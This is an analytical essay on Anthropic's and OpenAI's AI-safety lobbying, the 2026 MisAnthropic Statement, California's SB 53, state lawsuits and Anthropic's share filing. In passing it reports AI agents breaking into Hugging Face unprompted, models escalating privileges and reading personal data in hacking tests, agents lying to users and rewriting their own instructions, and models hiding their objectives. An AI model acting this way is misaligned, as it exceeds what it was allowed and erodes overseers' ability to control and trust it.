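METR's work inside Anthropic covered the company's research but not its dealings with politicians. Those dealings led to a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Some critics said Anthropic lobbied for weaker safety rules than it called for in public. Others said it wanted rules strict enough to cripple its competitors. Both groups thought Anthropic was using safety for its own benefit, but evidence for one accusation is often evidence against the other.

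### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI after warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

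About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal. They disagree sharply about AI. Holly Elmore and other leaders of PauseAI want to halt the development of more powerful models, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The phrase "self-serving regulation" probably helped them sign the same text, because people who find Anthropic's proposals too weak and people who find them too strict can both agree with it.

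The number of signatories on an open letter can't establish whether its accusations are true, because signing takes very little effort and most of the signatories have never seen Anthropic's internal work. A few have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI. Others know the subject well, such as Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

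*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges from the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is true, although it announced the change openly. The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

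In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. This general defence doesn't directly answer any of the three charges.

Anthropic's listing raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A reputation for safety may never have been worth more to the company than it was that autumn, so its public statements from those months are weaker evidence of sincerity than the same statements would have been in 2022.

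### Warning about self-improving AI while building it

Anthropic has publicly warned about the risks of AI. PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* quotes the company's fear that faults now rare in its models could multiply as those models develop the next generation, "until we lose control of them".

Dario Amodei went further in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He thought companies should do this "very carefully, if at all". He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

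He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

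Coxon's accusation is more credible than a signature on an open letter because he resigned ten weeks before the listing, and people who leave a company usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such public resignations before.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It also pointed to its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, which described the policy as setting out when to slow development. By then the policy required a delay in only two narrow situations, and the close race Coxon was describing was not one of them.

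In his November essay, Amodei denied that Anthropic's strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He said the company set an example that competitors felt pressure to follow. But he also wrote that this works better for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front and makes its strategy hard to distinguish in practice from the race Coxon described.

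The first charge is therefore largely accurate. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for much of the speedup. The warnings may still be sincere, because someone who believed that other companies would build self-improving AI anyway might both fear it and try to build it first. Hendrycks himself described "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is an accusation of self-deception. Anthropic's arguments over time give that accusation some support. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let careless competitors set the pace, and in November Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Each argument is reasonable, but all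 three led to the conclusion that Anthropic should keep building. The main evidence against the accusation is that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Many of Anthropic's employees share the worry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nearly half of them worked at Anthropic and about 330 at OpenAI. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees need little courage to sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed, so the letter is better evidence of widespread concern than of dissent, although 267 people still kept their names private.

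### Two California bills

In 2024, Anthropic lobbied over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. That July, it wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected to letting the state penalise a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency to oversee the rules. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted many of its suggestions. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it.

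Amodei described his part in this on 7 December 2026, after Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about legislation but should now be judged by their actions. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised his reply. Amodei said he had expected the bill to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all of these companies hated it. He said he had therefore drafted several alternative versions of its basic design, discussed them with the bill's sponsors, written most of Anthropic's letter and called the governor.

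The critics are right that Anthropic lobbied to weaken SB 1047. In the final version, the attorney general could generally sue only after a disaster or when one was imminent. But Anthropic then gave the bill more help than OpenAI, Google or Meta did. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported it. Newsom vetoed even the weaker version, so he would probably have vetoed the original too, and Anthropic's amendments are unlikely to have kept California from getting a stronger law.

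In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed three weeks later. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already did most of this, so it gave up little by supporting the bill, although several technology industry groups opposed it.

Amodei says the company has since pushed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in Illinois passing what he calls the strongest one in the country. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to a political campaign against Leading the Future, a fund opposed to strict AI regulation whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The donation was less than a day's revenue, but the campaign made enemies of people with far more money to spend on elections.

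### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

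The word "imminent" could make the power to block a model almost useless. If an evaluator found that a new model gave amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon, officials might still have to show that someone was about to use the model to make one, which they could rarely do before an attack was under way.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger one. That objection is especially awkward for Amodei, who in June had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, which takes a full day to say hello (*Policy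 on the AI Exponential*). If Congress is that slow, it might take years to replace a weak law.

The critics' preferred bill was also a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by the same two representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

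Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. This is the clearest conflict with its public position, because Amodei had opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic's explanations of the draft have changed in emphasis. When the bill leaked, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft translated the company's existing framework into legal language for a small number of congressional offices. It left out some ideas, such as those in the September pacing essay, because Anthropic was still working out how to turn them into law. In December,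 Amodei said it wasn't even a first draft, and that he hadn't read it because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said his team had gone beyond its task. He took responsibility for the mistakes, including the overly broad section on state laws.

These accounts don't flatly contradict one another, since a chief executive with 5,000 employees might well not read every document, even if he had rewritten a California bill himself. But a company's draft can influence a law whether or not its chief executive considers it serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that a bill circulated in this way shows legislators what the company is asking for and becomes a starting point for negotiation.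 Legislators would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would accept rules this weak.

Amodei's November essay asks for considerably more than the leaked bill did.

| Subject | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government power | Block the release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Block risky training as well |
| Outside evaluators | Assess companies and models periodically | Work inside companies with employee-like access |
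| Speed of AI-driven research | No limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |
| State laws | Overrides some | States can go further in most areas |

The essay may state what Anthropic had wanted all along, or the reaction to the leak may have pushed the company towards that position. Outsiders can't tell which, because after October Anthropic knew that people were watching.

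### The charge of regulatory capture

The Trump adviser David Sacks makes the opposite accusation. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Axios reported that he also called the November 2026 plan regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. After Amodei's December post, some social media users accused him of wanting strict rules to crush open-source models, which people can download and run themselves.

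A rule can favour a large company even if it applies to everyone equally. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in June, so it would pay about 0.04% of its revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay 20%. AI regulation does carry this danger, but SB 53 spares start-ups its most demanding duties, which apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google, could afford the $20 million as easily as Anthropic.

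The accusations of empty gestures and regulatory capture imply different burdens on companies. An empty gesture should burden neither Anthropic nor its competitors much, while capture requires rules that hurt competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. A sincere safety rule may burden every company, including the one proposing it.

| What Anthropic supports | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to competitors | Accusation it fits better |
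|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's reporting rules | Small | Small, but larger for companies that publish less | Empty gesture |
| The leaked bill | Small | Small | Empty gesture |
| Strict controls on chip exports to China | Small | Large for Chinese AI companies | Capture |
| Full legal liability for harm | Grows with its sales | Grows with their sales | Neither |
| A compulsory wait before AI-driven research | Large | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

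The leaked bill is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because a company trying to cripple its competitors through regulation would probably have drafted a bill with more power to block their models. Export controls fit the theory better, since many of the strongest open-source models are Chinese. Amodei's stated reason for the controls, though, is to stop authoritarian governments from getting powerful AI first. Neither accusation explains why he wants companies to remain fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on liability and on leaving states free to pass stronger laws.

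The compulsory wait could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on which models it covers. Suppose Anthropic reaches a new level of ability 60 days before OpenAI, and a law requires a 75-day wait before a company can use such a model in research. If the law covers every model at that level, OpenAI must wait too and Anthropic keeps its 60-day lead. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, OpenAI needn't wait and can start 15 days before Anthropic. This detail of a bill therefore matters to anyone worried about regulatory capture. Anthropic's voluntary wait covers only models that advance the frontier, but it lasts just 14 days.

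Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, which makes it less likely that the plan would hurt them more than Anthropic. It could still benefit all the leading companies at the expense of smaller ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and especially to trusting a company that is winning the race. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, when Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, and ahead in 2026, when he called for it. The models had also become much more dangerous by then, so the timing fits Amodei's explanation as well as Karpf's suspicion.

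### OpenAI in Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI's public and private positions have sometimes been further apart. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act. The officials were considering classing general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have meant strict rules on testing, transparency and human supervision. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, wasn't high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

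Altman could reasonably want a licence for future models far more powerful than GPT-3 and still think GPT-3 didn't need strict rules. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to defend, because that bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

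In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve companies of state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Many sensible people prefer federal rules because fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, but a voluntary partnership is far less strict than the licences Altman had recommended to the Senate two years earlier.

### What outsiders can learn from lobbying

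American companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports on how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to disclose whether they supported a bill or what changes they requested, so a report can list a safety bill without showing whether the company was trying to strengthen or defeat it. Trade associations can also oppose a bill on behalf of a company that supports regulation in public.

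Records of other contacts show who met but little about what they said. For example, Shaw (2026) found in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet with executives and lobbyists. The companies they met included Google and Nvidia, which were both lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

Leaks reveal much more, but they are a biased sample. Leakers usually want to embarrass someone, and journalists have little reason to publish a company's private request for a sensible rule. Politico's story about the draft bill got far more attention than Anthropic's work in Illinois. A company can also leak evidence of its own good behaviour.

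Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing every bill and amendment it gives to legislators, on the same day. Amodei said he would probably have published the October draft if it had been a serious attempt at a law. A promise to publish every draft would be better, because the company would no longer decide which ones counted as serious.

Even a complete record would need some interpretation, because a company can oppose a safety bill in good faith. The bill might make dangerous research harder to publish, duplicate another law, or require a test nobody knows how to run. A company may also accept a weaker bill because the stronger one can't pass. A good-faith opponent will usually propose another way to achieve the same goal, give the same reasons in public and private, and support the bill if legislators fix the problem. On SB 1047, Anthropic proposed an alternative and gave the amended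 bill cautious support. OpenAI said regulation should be federal, then asked for a voluntary federal scheme.

Amodei has said he will personally lobby for strong state and federal AI laws over the coming months. Because he won't be able to say he hadn't read the bills he supports, they will be a better test of Anthropic than the leaked draft.

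## Safety claims tested by law: California's statute, state lawsuits and securities filings

Anthropic mainly faced embarrassment when it withdrew its promise to pause. AI companies now also face legal penalties for getting some safety statements wrong. California introduced one on 1 January 2026, state consumer protection laws forbid deceiving customers, and federal securities law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus. In principle, a company that lies about safety has more to fear from these laws than an honest one, so statements covered by the laws should be more informative than those with no penalty for lying.

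### What SB 53 punishes

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. A company still decides what to promise, but because it must implement the framework, it breaks the law if it doesn't follow what it published. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

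Large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Google took five months to disclose whether outside evaluators had taken part in assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro, when its commitment to do so was only voluntary.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. "Material" roughly means important enough to change a reasonable person's judgement.

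Legislators then narrowed the ban. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they exempted statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an executive's sincere but careless belief doesn't qualify. The exemption still leaves companies a lot of room. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic publicly estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold but privately thought the figure might be higher. If this counts as a statement about catastrophic risk, the state could argue that omitting the private view made it misleading. Anthropic could answer that it had published its honest best estimate, and it would probably win.

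The ban also covers only claims about catastrophic risk. The text of the law, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A company could falsely claim that its chatbot was safe for teenagers without breaking this part of the law.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill (the United States Studies Centre still gives the higher figure). At its June 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about 11 minutes. A company would probably worry much more about a public finding that it had lied, which could drive away customers and give other plaintiffs something to quote.

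Companies must report summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but legislators made these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Companies must also notify the state of serious incidents. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists what the notice must contain. The list includes the date of the incident and a short description, but not the date the company discovered it.

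### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI was accused of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rates a model high when it could meaningfully help people do real harm by hacking, and the framework requires safeguards before release.

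OpenAI had several safeguards against people misusing the model, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced abilities. The Midas Project alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

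The two accusations are that OpenAI didn't follow its framework and that it misled people about this by writing in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards". That phrase is misleading if the framework required more than protection against misuse, and accurate otherwise.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the system card that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy.

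The same system card makes this defence harder to accept. In its introduction, OpenAI advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI may have meant its rule to cover a model that pursues a plan alone for days, not one that finishes a long job under a user's direction. But it should have said where the line was before it had a model near it. If OpenAI found its rule unclear, it could have amended it before the release. Instead, it published its clarification alongside the model that made it necessary, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it.

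The good-faith exemption protects statements, so it would help OpenAI more against the second accusation than the first. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably read its framework narrowly, its sentence about "associated safeguards" was probably lawful even if that reading was wrong. But whether OpenAI followed the framework depends on what the framework meant. The Midas Project can't ask a court to decide that, because only the attorney general can bring a case.

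The accusation arose partly because OpenAI had been cautious and rated the model high, even though its system card said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, which it could have defended, nobody could have accused it of omitting the safeguards that come with a high rating. An attorney general who punished this case harshly might therefore teach companies to rate their models lower. But the safeguards address a real danger. Five months later, a newer OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking it to.

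The Midas Project complains more broadly that AI companies write the standards by which others judge them, and that those standards are largely inadequate. SB 53 requires companies to keep their safety promises but does little to prevent those promises from being weak.

### Eight states against OpenAI

Consumer protection law covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined litigation against Meta in 2023.

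State consumer laws generally forbid businesses to deceive customers, whether by making false statements or by hiding something customers would want to know. In many states, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This removes the main obstacle to proving safety-washing, which is finding out what people inside the company knew and intended.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more, then misled them about the danger. AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. They also allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill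 themselves or hurt others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI's staff "are lying to Iowans".

OpenAI replied that its protections for young users include parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. AP notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states answer that the current product isn't clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

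A court will take OpenAI's checkable claims more seriously than its vague boasts, which judges usually dismiss as "puffery" on the theory that no sensible customer relies on them. OpenAI's description of its protections as "industry-leading" is close to puffery. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports a more specific claim by the company, that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The states can demand OpenAI's records to check that figure.

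The average could be correct even if a small group of teenagers uses ChatGPT for hours a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of teenagers use it for 8 minutes a day and the other 2% use it for five hours. The average is just under 14 minutes, but the lawsuits are mostly about heavy users like the 2%. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, but those teenagers may also use it for other things.

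The states' allegations also went well beyond harm to children. They accused OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models share human values. There is no agreed way to demonstrate that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

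The states have not yet proved these allegations, and they have a reason to prefer a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures in a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's honesty from a trial, because lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath. A company that settles early can often keep that material private.

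### Why Anthropic warned its own investors

Anthropic's safety statements faced another kind of legal scrutiny when it sold shares to the public. It published its registration filing, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. The filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

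Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more specific warnings. Anthropic said that Claude does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research from within. It also said that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It warned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

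A company about to sell shares has a selfish reason to emphasize its risks. If its registration filing contains a materially false statement or leaves out an important fact, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They have a much weaker case if the company disclosed the risk beforehand. Honest and dishonest companies would therefore both list many dangers, so Anthropic's list is weak evidence of how seriously it takes them.

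Admissions of past incidents are more informative. A company risks a lawsuit if it describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for doing this with the misuse of personal data. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors could sue over that reassurance if internal records contradicted it, so it is more credible than the same sentence in a blog post.

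Anthropic also admitted, in a later filing for the same listing on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. If it had hidden this, investors would have had an obvious case against it.

In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", created largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But in the section on risks, the company acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models, and that those models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Critics had made the same point for years, and Mills expects the tension to grow as shareholders press for better models.

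Before Anthropic's securities filing came out, The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that the company would describe the danger to humanity in terms of risks that securities lawyers recognise. Anthropic did so in places, warning for example that if safety measures fell behind, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" that hurt its business. The site also pointed out that Anthropic couldn't easily play down the danger, because one of its alignment leaders had spoken about it publicly. Employees' public statements can therefore limit what a company's lawyers leave out.

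Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote far less about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. The law gives them little reason to describe those risks in a share filing, where a danger counts only if it could affect the value of the investment. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to Chakravorti's idea, but a member of the public harmed by an omission in one can't sue the way an investor can.

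### Political backlash and requests for disclosure

Anthropic also told investors that its safety views could hurt the business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions as risks. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using them. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

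Anthropic wrote that it expected to continue its political advocacy. By then it had some evidence that acting on principle could win customers as well as lose them, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have been more conciliatory towards the US government just before listing its shares. The statement also protects Anthropic's executives, since shareholders who bought after reading it can hardly claim that the advocacy surprised them.

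That autumn, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, told Amodei to stop being alarmist and saw a contradiction in Anthropic inviting Americans to share in its growth while warning that its technology might end in human extinction, according to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, accepted the warnings and asked the company that same autumn to delay its IPO over safety and security concerns (AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026)).

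Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that in November, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico asked Anthropic to explain how it would manage the existential risks it had described, set an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and reveal more about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works. The founders control 50.1% of the votes, and would keep a great deal of power even if they owned only 10% of the shares. Anthropic says this structure protects its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure. That protection depends on the founders, because the structure also makes it hard for outside shareholders who want more caution to overrule them.

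The officials' most useful request was for Anthropic to report publicly how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debts and profits. Outsiders have had to guess how much Anthropic gave up by restricting Claude Mythos or postponing its next training run. Audited figures would let them tell an expensive delay from one that cost almost nothing. The figures would also help investors, since Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and would have to keep paying during a pause. The officials' letter became public the day before trading began, leaving Anthropic little time to answer it before the sale.

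### Customers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. If companies agree to hold back a better product, their customers lose much as they do when companies fix prices.

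To win, the subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives who separately express the same opinion haven't necessarily made one. The companies therefore have a stronger defence if their talk of a slowdown was empty. Someone who thinks Amodei's September essay was only public relations should expect this lawsuit to fail.

The threat of such suits makes a joint safety commitment riskier, and therefore more credible if companies still make one. But companies could also respond by avoiding specifics. Saying that AI is moving too fast is legally safer than proposing that all the leading companies wait 75 days, though only the proposal is precise enough to check. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which would reduce this problem if it covered public commitments as well as private meetings.

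### How much the law deters, and what it encourages

If a company cares only about money, it will make a false statement when

$$\text{gain from the statement} > q \times L$$

where $q$ is the chance that it loses in court and $L$ is what it would then lose. Under SB 53, the fine is at most $1 million. Even with a 50% chance of losing, a false statement pays if it is worth more than $500,000, unless the bad publicity costs more than the fine. A single day's delay to a major model could easily be worth more than that.

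Securities law can involve far larger sums. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its listing. If investors discovered a false safety statement and the shares fell 5% below the offering price as a result, they could claim about $4 billion. Even a 1% chance of losing in court would mean an expected loss of $40 million. But investors would have nothing to claim if the falsehood didn't affect the share price, even if it endangered other people.

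| Law | Who can sue | What creates liability | What a cautious lawyer might advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breaking the company's own framework, or misleading people about catastrophic risk | Promise less in the framework |
| State consumer protection | State attorneys general, and often customers | Deceiving customers | Avoid specific claims about safety |
| Securities | Investors and federal regulators | Misstating or omitting facts that matter to investors | Disclose every danger |
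| Antitrust | Customers, competitors and governments | Agreeing with competitors to restrict output | Don't propose a joint slowdown |

Of these, only securities law clearly pushes companies to say more. SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and reports, but they can fill them with language that is hard to violate. They can also say less in interviews and blog posts, where nothing requires them to discuss catastrophic risk. Candid warnings may help a company's opponents in court. The eight states argue that the harms from ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents were foreseeable, and a company's published warnings are good evidence of what it foresaw.

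Companies show some signs of having adapted their frameworks to the law. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so breaking that policy does not necessarily break the law. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy. OpenAI's narrow reading of its own framework in February is another possible sign of this adaptation.

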